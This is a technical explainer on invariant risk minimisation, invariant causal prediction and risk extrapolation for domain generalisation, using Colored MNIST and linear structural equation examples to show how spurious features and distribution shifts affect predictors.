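# Invariant risk minimisation and risk-variance penalties under covariate shift and noisy training environments

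## Environments, spurious features and the kinds of distribution shift

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) are domain generalisation methods. They train a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it also works on data from a new source. IRM looks for a representation of the inputs on which the same predictor is the best possible for every training source, and V-REx looks for a predictor whose average error is equal across them.

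*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with photographs of cows, mostly in green pasture, and camels, mostly in desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on a cow on a sandy beach. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the target in training but its relation to the target changes from place to place. The shape of the animal is an invariant feature, since its relation to the target is the same everywhere.

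### Environments, risk and the worst case

An environment, or domain, is one source of data with its own joint distribution $P_e(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and target $Y$. It may be a hospital, a camera, a country or a season. The variables and the task stay the same across environments; only the distribution differs. The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_e(f)=\mathbb{E}_{P_e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

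Here $\mathbb{E}_{P_e}$ is the average over examples from $P_e$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a single prediction is. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate.

Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), merges the data from all training environments and minimises the average loss over the pool. When the environments contribute equally many examples, this amounts to minimising the plain average of the training risks, as estimated from the sample. Domain generalisation has a harder target, the worst-case risk

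$$R_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}}R_e(f)$$

where OOD stands for "out of distribution" and $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains the training environments together with related ones that supplied no data.

A low average risk on the pooled data does not guarantee a low maximum risk across environments, because the average covers only the environments in the pool and the maximum may occur in another. Suppose that cows stand in pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from a second. A rule based on the background does well in both countries, and therefore on the pooled data, but it can be wrong almost every time on a beach. Pooling also removes the gap between 80% and 90%, which is the only sign in the data that the background is unreliable, and leaves only the 85% average. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the makers of MNIST, the standard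 collection of handwritten digits, deliberately shuffled images from different writers and conditions so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures.

Keeping the environments separate does not provide a guarantee by itself either. Zhao (2026) gives a short proof in *From Approximation to Emergence*. If the new environment contains inputs from a region $A$ that the training inputs never reach, two versions of it can agree outside $A$ and assign opposite labels inside. Both versions are compatible with the same training data, so a learner must return the same predictor for both, and with two classes that predictor gets at least half of $A$ wrong in at least one version.

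Success depends on which environments $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains. No method can succeed if the set allows arbitrary labellings, but a set that is too narrow may leave out the shift that occurs in use. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020), which introduced V-REx, expresses its assumptions through the choice of this set and uses differences between the training environments to inform that choice. This works only if the relationship between the spurious feature and the label varies across the training environments. If the background agreed with the label equally often in every training country, nothing in the data would distinguish it from an invariant feature.

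### Covariate shift and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs $X$ and targets $Y$ factors as $P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$, and either factor can change between environments. Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays fixed, and concept shift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$.

Krueger and colleagues give a schematic example in which $X$ is 0, 1 or 2 and $Y$ is 0 or 1. With numbers filled in, it shows both shifts from the same starting environment, A.

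| Environment | P(X=0) | P(X=1) | P(X=2) | P(Y=1 given X=0) | P(Y=1 given X=1) | P(Y=1 given X=2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B (covariate shift) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C (concept shift) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In A the best rule answers 1 when $X=0$ and 0 otherwise, and its error rate is 0.20. In B the same rule is still the best, but its error rate rises to 0.26 because the difficult input $X=0$ is more common. In C its error rate is 0.44, while a different rule that answers 1 when $X=2$ would have an error rate of 0.20. Covariate shift can therefore raise the risk of a predictor that is still optimal, whereas concept shift can mean that the predictor is no longer optimal.

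*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the stock example of covariate shift, a vision model that learns from daytime pictures and then runs at night. Covariate shift is harder to distinguish from a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ in this example than it looks. If no training picture has the brightness of a night scene, the training data do not determine $P(Y\mid X)$ for night scenes, so it makes little sense to ask whether it has changed.

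Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of concept shift is arbitrary in this situation. Their repair is to pair each training input with nearby inputs from the new environment, using the cheapest way of moving one input distribution onto the other (plus a small smoothing term), and to compare the target distributions within the pairs. With the two shifts so defined, they show that

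$$\text{new risk}\;\le\;\text{training risk}+c_1\cdot\text{covariate shift}+c_2\cdot\text{concept shift}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on how steeply the predictor and the loss can change. They estimated both terms on measurements from 180 families of enzymes, training on 60 families and predicting the transition temperatures of mutants in the other 120. They put the poor generalisation there down to a large concept shift between families.

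### Causes, effects and interventions

In practice the two shifts often arrive together, and a causal description of the data makes it clear why. A structural equation model is a list of assignments, one for each variable, that compute the variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term. Arjovsky and colleagues use this one:

$$X_1\leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+N(0,1)$$

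Here $N(0,\sigma^2)$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ both help to predict $Y$, but $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of it. An intervention replaces one or more of the assignments, and each intervention defines a new environment.

When $\sigma^2=1$, the best prediction of $Y$ is $\tfrac12X_1+\tfrac12X_2$. If we widen the spread of $X_1$ and keep the equations for $Y$ and $X_2$ the same, the input distribution changes but the best prediction doesn't, so this is pure covariate shift. If we instead intervene on the effect by replacing $X_2$ with noise unconnected to $Y$, the input distribution changes because $X_2$ no longer moves with $X_1$, and the best prediction also changes, to $X_1$ alone. The assignment for $Y$ stays the same in both cases. Krueger and colleagues call a change that comes from interventions on the inputs an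 interventional shift, and note that it can involve covariate shift, concept shift or both.

In the same model, pooled training can do very badly in the worst case. With two training environments, $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$, least squares on the pooled data gives $\tfrac1{16}X_1+\tfrac{15}{16}X_2$, which has a mean squared error of about 0.92 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second. Predicting with $X_1$ alone gives errors of 10 and 20. But if an intervention sets $X_2$ to one million, the pooled predictor's error rises to nearly $10^{12}$, while the error of $X_1$ is still $\sigma^2$. Arjovsky and colleagues count an intervention as valid if it preserves the expected value of $Y$ given its direct causes and keeps the variance of $Y$'s noise within a finite range. Over all environments produced by valid interventions, $\hat Y=X_1$ is the only rule with a finite worst-case risk.

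Whether real problems look like this depends on the direction of causation, which can be hard to determine. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which two students discuss the problem. One cites the view that digit recognition predicts a cause from its effect, because the writer had a digit in mind before writing it. The other replies that the labels in most datasets come from people who looked at the picture, so the picture causes the label and $P(Y\mid X)$ should be fairly stable. They agree that some targets do not come from the input, such as a biopsy result that a model must predict from an X-ray of the same patient. Krueger and colleagues observe that a non-causal feature can also be invariant if the environments never disturb it, so "invariant" and "causal" are not quite synonyms.

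### Colored MNIST

Much of the argument about IRM and V-REx turns on a small artificial dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST. They made each example in four steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0–4, 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to obtain the final label $Y$.
3. Copy $Y$ into a colour code, and flip the code with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
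4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The shape of the digit indicates only the preliminary label. The final label differs from the preliminary one in a quarter of cases, so the best rule based on shape alone is right 75% of the time. Colour is assigned from the final label, after the flip, so a rule based on colour is not limited to 75%.

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
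|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Across the two training environments combined, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time. Adding shape does not improve this accuracy, because colour is more likely to be right when the two disagree. The most accurate rule for the pooled data therefore uses colour alone.

A network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM came close to following this rule. Its accuracy was 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test environment, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The excess over 85% in training presumably comes from fitting individual images. The same kind of network, trained on images without colour, reached 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test environment.

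In causal terms, shape is a cause of the label and colour is an effect of it. The three environments differ by an intervention on colour, which produces both kinds of shift. Among the digits 5–9, 65% and 70% of images are red in the two training environments and 30% at test, so the distribution of inputs changes. The relation of target to input also changes, because the probability that a red digit from this group has the label 1 is 92% and 96% in training and 25% at test.

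Theoretical work often reduces Colored MNIST to two bits. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version from earlier work in which one bit stands for shape and differs from the label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment. The other bit stands for colour and differs from the label with probability $\beta_e$, which varies between environments. Colored MNIST corresponds to $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta_e=0.2$, $0.1$ and $0.9$.

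### Three meanings of "noisy environments"

Authors who write about noise in this field may mean any of three things:

- Target noise that differs between environments: the random part of $Y$ has a larger variance in some environments than in others (Krueger and colleagues call this domain-heteroskedasticity), so the irreducible error, the loss that remains even for the best possible predictor, differs as well.
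- Input noise: a random disturbance that is independent of the target corrupts the observed features, as when snow covers a dog in one set of photographs and water wets it in another, the example that Jin and colleagues give.
- Label noise: a random process switches each training label to another class at a given rate, which is the setting of Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*.

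The 25% flips in Colored MNIST resemble label noise, and Qiao and Low treat imperfect invariant features as a case of it. But in Colored MNIST the colour is based on the label after the flip, so it carries information about which labels were flipped, and a model that uses colour can exceed the 75% ceiling. Qiao and Low add their noise to a finished dataset, so no feature, spurious or invariant, helps to predict the flips, and a model can fit the flipped examples only by memorising them.

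## Requiring one predictor to be optimal in every environment

IRM developed out of a statistical method for finding the causes of a target $Y$. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) use the fact that the distribution of $Y$ given all its direct causes stays the same when somebody intervenes on any variable other than $Y$. This usually stops being true if we leave out a cause or add an effect, so comparing environments can show which inputs are the causes.

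### Invariant causal prediction

In the linear version of their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), Peters and his co-authors assume that some set $S^*$ of the inputs satisfies the same equation in every environment:

$$Y=\mu+X_{S^*}\cdot\gamma+\varepsilon$$

The intercept $\mu$, the coefficients $\gamma$ and the whole distribution of the noise $\varepsilon$ must be the same everywhere, and the noise must be independent of the inputs in $S^*$. The inputs themselves may have any distribution. The direct causes of $Y$ form such a set as long as no environment comes from an intervention on $Y$ and no hidden variable affects both $Y$ and its causes. The procedure has three steps:

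1. For each subset of the inputs, regress $Y$ on that subset and test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals (the errors of the regression) agree across environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail the test at a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
3. Report the inputs that belong to every remaining subset.

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the reported inputs all belong to $S^*$. This holds because $S^*$ itself passes the test with at least that probability, and when it does, the intersection cannot contain anything outside $S^*$. The tradeoff is that ICP often reports few inputs. If there is only one environment, the empty subset passes and ICP reports no causes.

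Peters and colleagues simulated 100 kinds of random linear system, with 1,000 datasets for each. ICP kept the rate of false selections at 5% or lower, while other methods' rates reached 40% or more. ICP was less successful at recovering the exact set of causes. It did best in 23 of the 100 settings, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise did best in 54.

The number of subsets doubles with every additional input, so 20 inputs give about a million. For a dataset of 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues first cut the candidates to ten per target gene and then tested subsets of at most three. Images are harder still, both because they have many pixels and because ICP can only select from the variables it receives, and no subset of pixels represents the shape of the cow.

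### One cause, one effect and a changing noise level

The requirement of equal noise causes trouble even with two inputs. The structural equation model from the previous section, which is Example 1 in the paper by Arjovsky and colleagues, shows why. In it $X_1$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X_2$, and the noise variance $s=\sigma^2$ of $X_1$ and $Y$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. There are four possible regressions:

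| Inputs used | Coefficients, s=10 | Coefficients, s=20 | Mean squared error, s=10 | Mean squared error, s=20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 | 40 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.952 |

In general, the regression on both inputs has coefficients $1/(s+1)$ on $X_1$ and $s/(s+1)$ on $X_2$, and the regression on $X_2$ alone has coefficient $s/(s+\tfrac12)$. $X_2$ is a copy of $Y$ with a fixed amount of noise, so it becomes more useful relative to $X_1$ as $X_1$ predicts $Y$ less precisely. Among regressions that use at least one input, only the regression on $X_1$ alone has a coefficient that does not depend on $s$.

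ICP rejects this regression because its residual variance doubles from one environment to the other. With unlimited data, it rejects all four regressions and identifies no cause. With a thousand examples per environment, the two regressions that use $X_2$ usually pass, because their residual variances differ by less than 5%, too little for the test to detect reliably. ICP then takes the intersection of their predictors and reports $X_2$, an effect of $Y$, as a cause. This does not contradict the guarantee, since the noise in $Y$ violates the assumption behind it. Peters and colleagues describe an extension for targets that are disturbed in a few environments, but it requires a majority of environments to be undisturbed.

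Two other approaches also fail here. One is to minimise the largest training risk instead of the average. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. In this example, every weighted average of the two environments gives $X_2$ a coefficient between 0.909 and 0.952, so no choice of weights gives a predictor that uses $X_1$ alone. The other, common in domain adaptation, is to look for features whose distribution is the same in all environments. This would discard $X_1$, because its variance differs between the two environments.

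### The definition of an invariant predictor

IRM splits the predictor into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. (The literature says "classifier" even when the task is regression.) $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments $\mathcal E$ if a single $w$ is optimal in all of them:

$$w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{for all }e\in\mathcal E$$

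Here $\bar w$ ranges over all functions of the features. For squared loss and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), the best prediction at a feature value $h$ is the average of $Y$ among the examples with that value. One function can therefore be optimal in two environments $e$ and $e'$ exactly when

$$\mathbb E_e[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]=\mathbb E_{e'}[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]$$

for every $h$ that occurs in both. Arjovsky and colleagues state this equivalence, and Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, supply a proof for squared loss and for binary classification with the logistic loss.

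Only the conditional mean has to agree across environments. In Example 1 the mean of $Y$ given $X_1=h$ is $h$ in both environments, so $\Phi(X)=X_1$ satisfies the definition even though the variance of $Y$ around that mean is 10 in one and 20 in the other. This is the main difference from ICP, and Arjovsky and colleagues intended it because they argue that noise levels vary in real problems without changing the optimal prediction rule.

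For a binary label, an invariant conditional mean implies an invariant conditional distribution, because the mean is the probability that $Y=1$. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, accordingly writes the condition for cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers as independence of $Y$ and the environment given $\Phi(X)$. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that several later methods, including V-REx, rely on invariance of the full conditional distribution. In regression, that is a stronger requirement than IRM's.

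The invariance condition applies only to values of $h$ that occur in both environments. Suppose that one environment contains only daytime pictures and another only night pictures. If $\Phi$ preserves brightness, the two environments share no feature values, so any such $\Phi$ satisfies the condition. The classifier $w$ can apply one rule to bright pictures and a different rule to dark ones.

Useless representations can pass as well. In Example 1 a constant $\Phi$ is invariant, since the mean of $Y$ is zero in both environments. IRM therefore combines the requirement with a search for low risk. Let $\mathcal E_{\mathrm{tr}}$ be the set of the $m$ training environments, and call a pair $(\Phi,w)$ admissible if $w$ is optimal for $\Phi$ in every one of them. IRM minimises the total training risk under the constraint that the pair is admissible:

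$$\min_{\text{admissible }(\Phi,w)}\ \big[R_1(w\circ\Phi)+\dots+R_m(w\circ\Phi)\big]$$

### From the definition to IRMv1

This is a two-level problem. Checking a single candidate $\Phi$ requires finding the best classifier for it in each environment, and a neural network passes through many thousands of candidates during training. Arjovsky and colleagues take five steps to replace this problem with one that ordinary gradient descent can handle.

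**From constraint to penalty.** They drop the constraint and add a term to the loss that grows as $w$ moves away from being optimal:

$$\sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{\mathrm{tr}}}R_e(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\,D(w,\Phi,e)$$

The penalty strength $\lambda$ controls how much the risk can increase in exchange for invariance. The constraint holds exactly only in the limit of infinite $\lambda$, so with any finite $\lambda$ the predictor can still rely to some extent on a spurious feature if this lowers the risk enough.

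**A penalty for linear classifiers.** The next assumption is that $w$ is linear and the loss is squared error. The best $w$ for environment $e$ then has a closed form, the solution of the normal equations of least squares:

$$w_e=\mathbb E_e[\Phi(X)\Phi(X)^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb E_e[\Phi(X)Y]$$

The obvious penalty is the squared distance between $w$ and $w_e$, but it behaves badly. Take Example 1 with $\Phi(X)=(X_1,\,cX_2)$ and $w=(1,0)$, so that $c$ controls how much of the spurious feature the representation lets through. For any $c\neq0$ the squared distance is

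$$\Big(\frac{s}{s+1}\Big)^2\Big(1+\frac1{c^2}\Big)$$

and at $c=0$ it drops to zero. The least-squares solution compensates for a small $c$ with a huge second coefficient, so the penalty explodes just before it reaches the right answer. Gradient descent would push $c$ away from zero.

The remedy is to avoid the matrix inversion and to measure how far $w$ is from satisfying the normal equations:

$$D_{\mathrm{lin}}(w,\Phi,e)=\big\|\mathbb E_e[\Phi(X)\Phi(X)^\top]\,w-\mathbb E_e[\Phi(X)Y]\big\|^2$$

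In the same example this equals $c^2s^2$, a smooth parabola with its minimum at $c=0$. It is zero if and only if $w$ is an optimal linear classifier for that environment. For general $\Phi$ it is not convex, so training can stop in a poor local solution.

Multiplying $\Phi$ by a small number $k$ and dividing $w$ by $k$ leaves the predictor unchanged but multiplies the penalty $D_{\mathrm{lin}}$ by $k^2$. Training could therefore make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing any prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing $w$ in advance. In principle this loses no generality, provided the class of representations is flexible enough to absorb any invertible change to the classifier. The remaining task is to find a $\Phi$ for which the fixed $w$ is optimal in every environment.

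**A single number is enough.** If any non-zero $w$ will do, so will $(1,0,\dots,0)$, which ignores every feature except the first. For linear representations, Arjovsky and colleagues show that this loses nothing. Write the whole predictor as a vector of coefficients $v=\Phi^\top w$, and suppose that each risk is convex and differentiable in $v$. Then $v$ is an invariant predictor for some linear $\Phi$ if and only if

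$$v^\top\nabla R_e(v)=0\quad\text{for all }e\in\mathcal E_{\mathrm{tr}}$$

The predictors available from a given $\Phi$ form a linear subspace that contains $v$. If $v$ has the lowest risk in this subspace, the gradient of the risk at $v$ must be perpendicular to the subspace, and so to $v$. Conversely, if $v$ is perpendicular to the gradients in all environments, the representation that outputs the single number $v^\top X$ works, with a classifier that multiplies by 1. The condition means that scaling all the predictions by a common factor must not reduce the risk in any environment.

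For Example 1 we can solve this condition by hand. In the environment with variance $s$ it reads

$$s\,v_1^2+2s\,v_1v_2+(2s+1)\,v_2^2=s\,v_1+2s\,v_2$$

which is an ellipse in the plane of the two coefficients. Doubling the equation for $s=10$ and subtracting the one for $s=20$ leaves $v_2^2=0$, and then $v_1$ must be 0 or 1. The two ellipses touch at $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ and nowhere else. The first solution has a total risk of 60 and the second of 30, so IRM selects $X_1$ alone. The pooled least-squares predictor has a total risk of about 1.9, but it lies on neither ellipse.

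The solution at zero always satisfies the condition and may be separate from the solution we want, so the result can depend on where training starts.

**Other losses.** With squared loss and a scalar classifier, $D_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is, up to a constant factor, the squared derivative of the risk with respect to $w$ at $w=1$. Such a derivative exists for any differentiable loss, and if the loss is convex in $w$, a zero derivative means that $w=1$ is optimal. This gives the practical objective, IRMv1:

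$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{\mathrm{tr}}}R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2$$

$\Phi$ is now the entire predictor, usually a neural network, and $w$ is a dummy variable used only to differentiate with respect to it. In a classification network, $w$ multiplies all the output scores. The penalty is then zero when making the network uniformly more or less confident would not lower the loss in any environment.

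Squaring a noisy gradient gives a biased estimate of the penalty, because the square is positive on average even if the true gradient is zero. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore multiply the gradients from two independent random batches of the same environment, which gives an unbiased estimate.

### Where the derivation loses invariance

The assumption that matters most is that the classifier is linear. The original definition compares the mean of $Y$ across environments at every feature value $h$, whereas the IRMv1 penalty imposes only one equation per environment. For squared loss, this equation is $\mathbb E_e[\Phi(X)^2]=\mathbb E_e[\Phi(X)Y]$, which averages over all the examples in that environment. A predictor can satisfy it by predicting too high for some values of $h$ and too low for others, as long as the errors cancel out in the average.

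Kamath and colleagues show that for squared and logistic loss, with $\Phi$ free to be any function, a scalar classifier admits exactly the same predictors as a linear classifier of any dimension. Replacing a linear classifier with a scalar is therefore harmless. The harm comes from the earlier step of replacing arbitrary classifiers with linear ones, because every truly invariant predictor passes the linear test but others may pass too.

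In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour disagrees with it 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% of the time at test. With unlimited data, the test loss is 0.18 for the original form of IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for IRM with a scalar classifier. The predictor from the scalar version depends on colour more strongly than ERM's does.

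Arjovsky and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They note that a representation that outputs zero for every input has no penalty even when the mean of $Y$ differs between environments, and they rely on the risk term to rule it out. They left open whether the two terms together rule out all other non-invariant predictors, and the two-bit example shows that they do not. Their plots for Colored MNIST also show that a linear classifier sometimes cannot express the relation between a neural network's output and the label, and there is seldom a reason to expect that it could.

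Two more assumptions, an infinite $\lambda$ and exactly known risks, fail in every real application. A predictor that is invariant for the true distributions generally has a non-zero penalty on a finite sample, and Kamath and colleagues call IRM "extremely fragile to sampling".

A representation that is too simple causes the opposite problem. If $Y=X^2$ and $X$ is Gaussian with mean zero and a different variance in each environment, $X$ is the only cause of $Y$, but the only invariant linear predictor is zero. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest lowering the penalty in such cases, which moves the method back towards ERM. IRMv1 can fail even without label noise, as a later section explains.

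### How many environments are enough

Invariance across the training environments is useful only if it extends to new ones. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does for a class of linear problems. They assume that

$$Y=Z_1\cdot\gamma+\varepsilon,\qquad X=S(Z_1,Z_2)$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$. The learner observes neither $Z_1$ nor $Z_2$, only $X$, which is a linear mixture of them. $Z_2$ may depend on $Z_1$ and on the noise in any way, as an effect of $Y$ would, and this dependence may change between environments. A linear map must be able to recover $Z_1$ from $X$. Unlike ICP's guarantee, this needs neither equal noise distributions nor observed causes.

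Let $X$ have $d$ dimensions, and let $\Phi$ be a $d\times d$ matrix of rank $r$, which means that it preserves $r$ independent directions of the input. The training environments must be in "linear general position". There must be more than $d-r+d/r$ of them, and for every non-zero vector $x$ the vectors

$$\mathbb E_e[XX^\top]\,x-\mathbb E_e[X\varepsilon]$$

one for each environment, must span more than $d-r$ dimensions. The theorem then states that if $\Phi$ and $w$ satisfy the normal equations in all training environments, they give an invariant predictor in all environments.

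The proof works by counting dimensions. Let $x$ be the difference between the learned coefficients and the correct ones, which use $Z_1$ only. The normal equations imply that $\Phi$ sends each of the vectors above to zero. Since $\Phi$ has rank $r$, its null space has dimension $d-r$, but if $x$ were nonzero, the vectors would span more than $d-r$ dimensions. So $x$ is zero and the learned coefficients are the correct ones.

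Arjovsky and colleagues also show that, with enough environments, almost every choice of the matrices $\mathbb E_e[XX^\top]$ meets the condition. The exceptions include some natural cases, such as Example 1. If only $\sigma^2$ changes, the environments fail the condition however many there are, because $\Phi(X)=X_2-2X_1$ is uncorrelated with $Y$ in all of them and so elicits the zero predictor. IRM still finds the right answer there with two environments, because the zero predictor has a higher risk, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary for success.

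The theorem requires more than 45 environments when the input has 50 dimensions and the representation has rank 10, and it would require thousands for images. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic and report that two environments are often enough in experiments. In one test, they extended Example 1 to ten causal and ten non-causal features and trained on three environments. They ran eight variants, some with hidden common causes or scrambled inputs. IRMv1 estimated the coefficients more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP rejected most of the inputs, including the real causes.

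Rosenfeld and colleagues object that the theorem doesn't connect the rank of $\Phi$ to the objective that IRM minimises, or describe what happens with fewer environments. They study a classification problem in which the label shifts the means of two groups of Gaussian features. The shift is the same in every environment for the invariant group and varies between environments for the other group, which has $d_e$ features. When the observed inputs are a linear function of these features, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor from more than $d_e$ environments, apart from degenerate cases, but its solution relies on the varying features if there are $d_e$ or fewer environments and their shifts are linearly independent.

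This again follows from counting equations. A learner can combine the $d_e$ varying features into a single new feature whose best coefficient must be the same in every environment. This requirement gives one linear equation per environment in $d_e$ unknowns, so a solution exists whenever there are at most $d_e$ environments. The combined feature looks invariant in training and helps to predict the label, so a predictor that includes it scores better on the IRM objective. The success with three environments in the extended Example 1 is probably partly due to its design, in which a single number controls how all ten non-causal features change.

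Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear problems, and Rosenfeld and colleagues give a reason to doubt that one holds in general. They construct a predictor that uses only invariant features close to the training environments and behaves like the ERM solution everywhere else. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as $d_e$ grows, so in high dimensions it looks like an excellent solution. Yet in a new environment far enough from the training ones, it is equivalent to ERM on nearly all inputs. This weakens the case for IRM considerably, since IRM was designed for deep networks, which the linear theorem does not cover. However, the hardness result shows only that such a predictor exists, and gradient descent might not find it.

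The usefulness of a set of environments depends more on how they differ than on how many there are. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution and provide no information about invariance. By contrast, two environments can be enough for ICP to identify all the causes of the target $Y$ in a linear Gaussian system, if the second randomly rescales the noise of every variable except $Y$. Splitting a dataset by a recorded variable can create useful differences but can also destroy the invariance. Peters and colleagues show that the split is safe for ICP if the variable is not an effect of $Y$, for example because it precedes $Y$ in time. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, regards the lack of a general recipe for choosing environments as a central obstacle to the approach.

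## Requiring equal risk in every environment

Checking the IRM condition requires finding the best classifier for each environment. Risk extrapolation (REx) requires only the predictor's risk in each environment, and aims to make these risks low and equal. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues developed REx in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2021), the conference version of the V-REx paper. REx extends group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the largest training risk.

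### The limits of minimising the worst training risk

Group DRO protects against every mixture of the training environments. A mixture gives each environment a weight $q_e\ge0$, with the weights summing to one, and the risk in the mixture is the weighted average of the training risks. As Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, point out, this average is largest when all the weight falls on the environment with the highest risk:

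$$\max_{q_e\ge0,\ \sum_e q_e=1}\ \sum_e q_eR_e(f)=\max_eR_e(f)$$

In one test of group DRO, the groups were the four combinations of bird (waterbird or landbird) and background (water or land). Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. With a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights, group DRO correctly classified 84.6% of the test pictures in its worst group, against 21.3% for ERM. With the usual weak penalty, the figures were 76.9% and 60.0%. The gap shrank because both networks then fitted the training pictures perfectly, which left almost no risk to reduce in any group.

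Group DRO can succeed on this task because the background is misleading in two of the four groups. If the groups are the training environments of Colored MNIST, however, colour predicts the label better than shape in both of them, so minimising the worst training risk does not lead the model to stop using colour.

Proposition 2 in the IRM paper, the reweighting result from the previous section, makes this general. Arjovsky and colleagues consider the slightly broader goal of minimising the largest value of $R_e(f)-r_e$, where the constant $r_e$ is a baseline that can allow for an environment's noise. This is the same as minimising a number $M$ subject to $R_e(f)-r_e\le M$ for every training environment. The Lagrangian, which combines the goal and the constraints with one multiplier $q_e\ge0$ per constraint, is

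$$M+\sum_eq_e\big(R_e(f)-r_e-M\big)$$

At the solution, the Lagrangian's derivative with respect to $M$ is zero, so the multipliers $q_e$ sum to one. Its gradient with respect to $f$ is also zero, so $f$ is a stationary point of the weighted average $\sum_e q_e R_e(f)$, and minimises it if the risks are convex. The baselines can change the weights but cannot make any of them negative.

In Colored MNIST, reweighting the two training environments therefore never makes shape the better predictor. Krueger and colleagues trained a network on this dataset with group DRO. Its accuracy was 88.9% in training and 22.3% in the test environment, where it did not do much better than a network trained with ERM.

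### Negative weights

Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) lets the weights go below zero, down to a limit $q_{\min}$ that the user chooses. The weights still sum to one. For $m$ training environments, the objective has a closed form:

$$\max_{q_e\ge q_{\min},\ \sum_eq_e=1}\ \sum_eq_eR_e(f)=(1-m\,q_{\min})\max_eR_e(f)+q_{\min}\sum_eR_e(f)$$

The maximum gives every environment except the worst the smallest permitted weight and the worst one the remainder, $1-(m-1)q_{\min}$. Setting $q_{\min}=0$ recovers group DRO. If $\bar R$ is the average training risk, we can also write the objective as

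$$\bar R(f)+(1-m\,q_{\min})\big(\max_eR_e(f)-\bar R(f)\big)$$

so a more negative $q_{\min}$ means a heavier penalty on the gap between the worst risk and the average. As $q_{\min}$ goes to minus infinity, only predictors with exactly equal risks keep a finite objective.

Negative weights are useful because they can describe environments outside the range of the training data. The environments of Colored MNIST differ only in how often the colour disagrees with the label, and this rate changes in proportion to the weights. The table shows the resulting error rates of the two simple rules.

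| Weights on the two training environments | Error of the colour rule | Error of the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 15% | 25% |
| 1 and 0 | 20% | 25% |
| 2 and −1 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 and −3 | 50% | 25% |
| 8 and −7 | 90% | 25% |
| 10 and −9 | 110% | 25% |

The weights 8 and −7 reproduce the test environment exactly, and although one weight is negative, every probability in that environment is between 0 and 1. Of these two rules, MM-REx selects shape when $q_{\min}$ is below −0.5.

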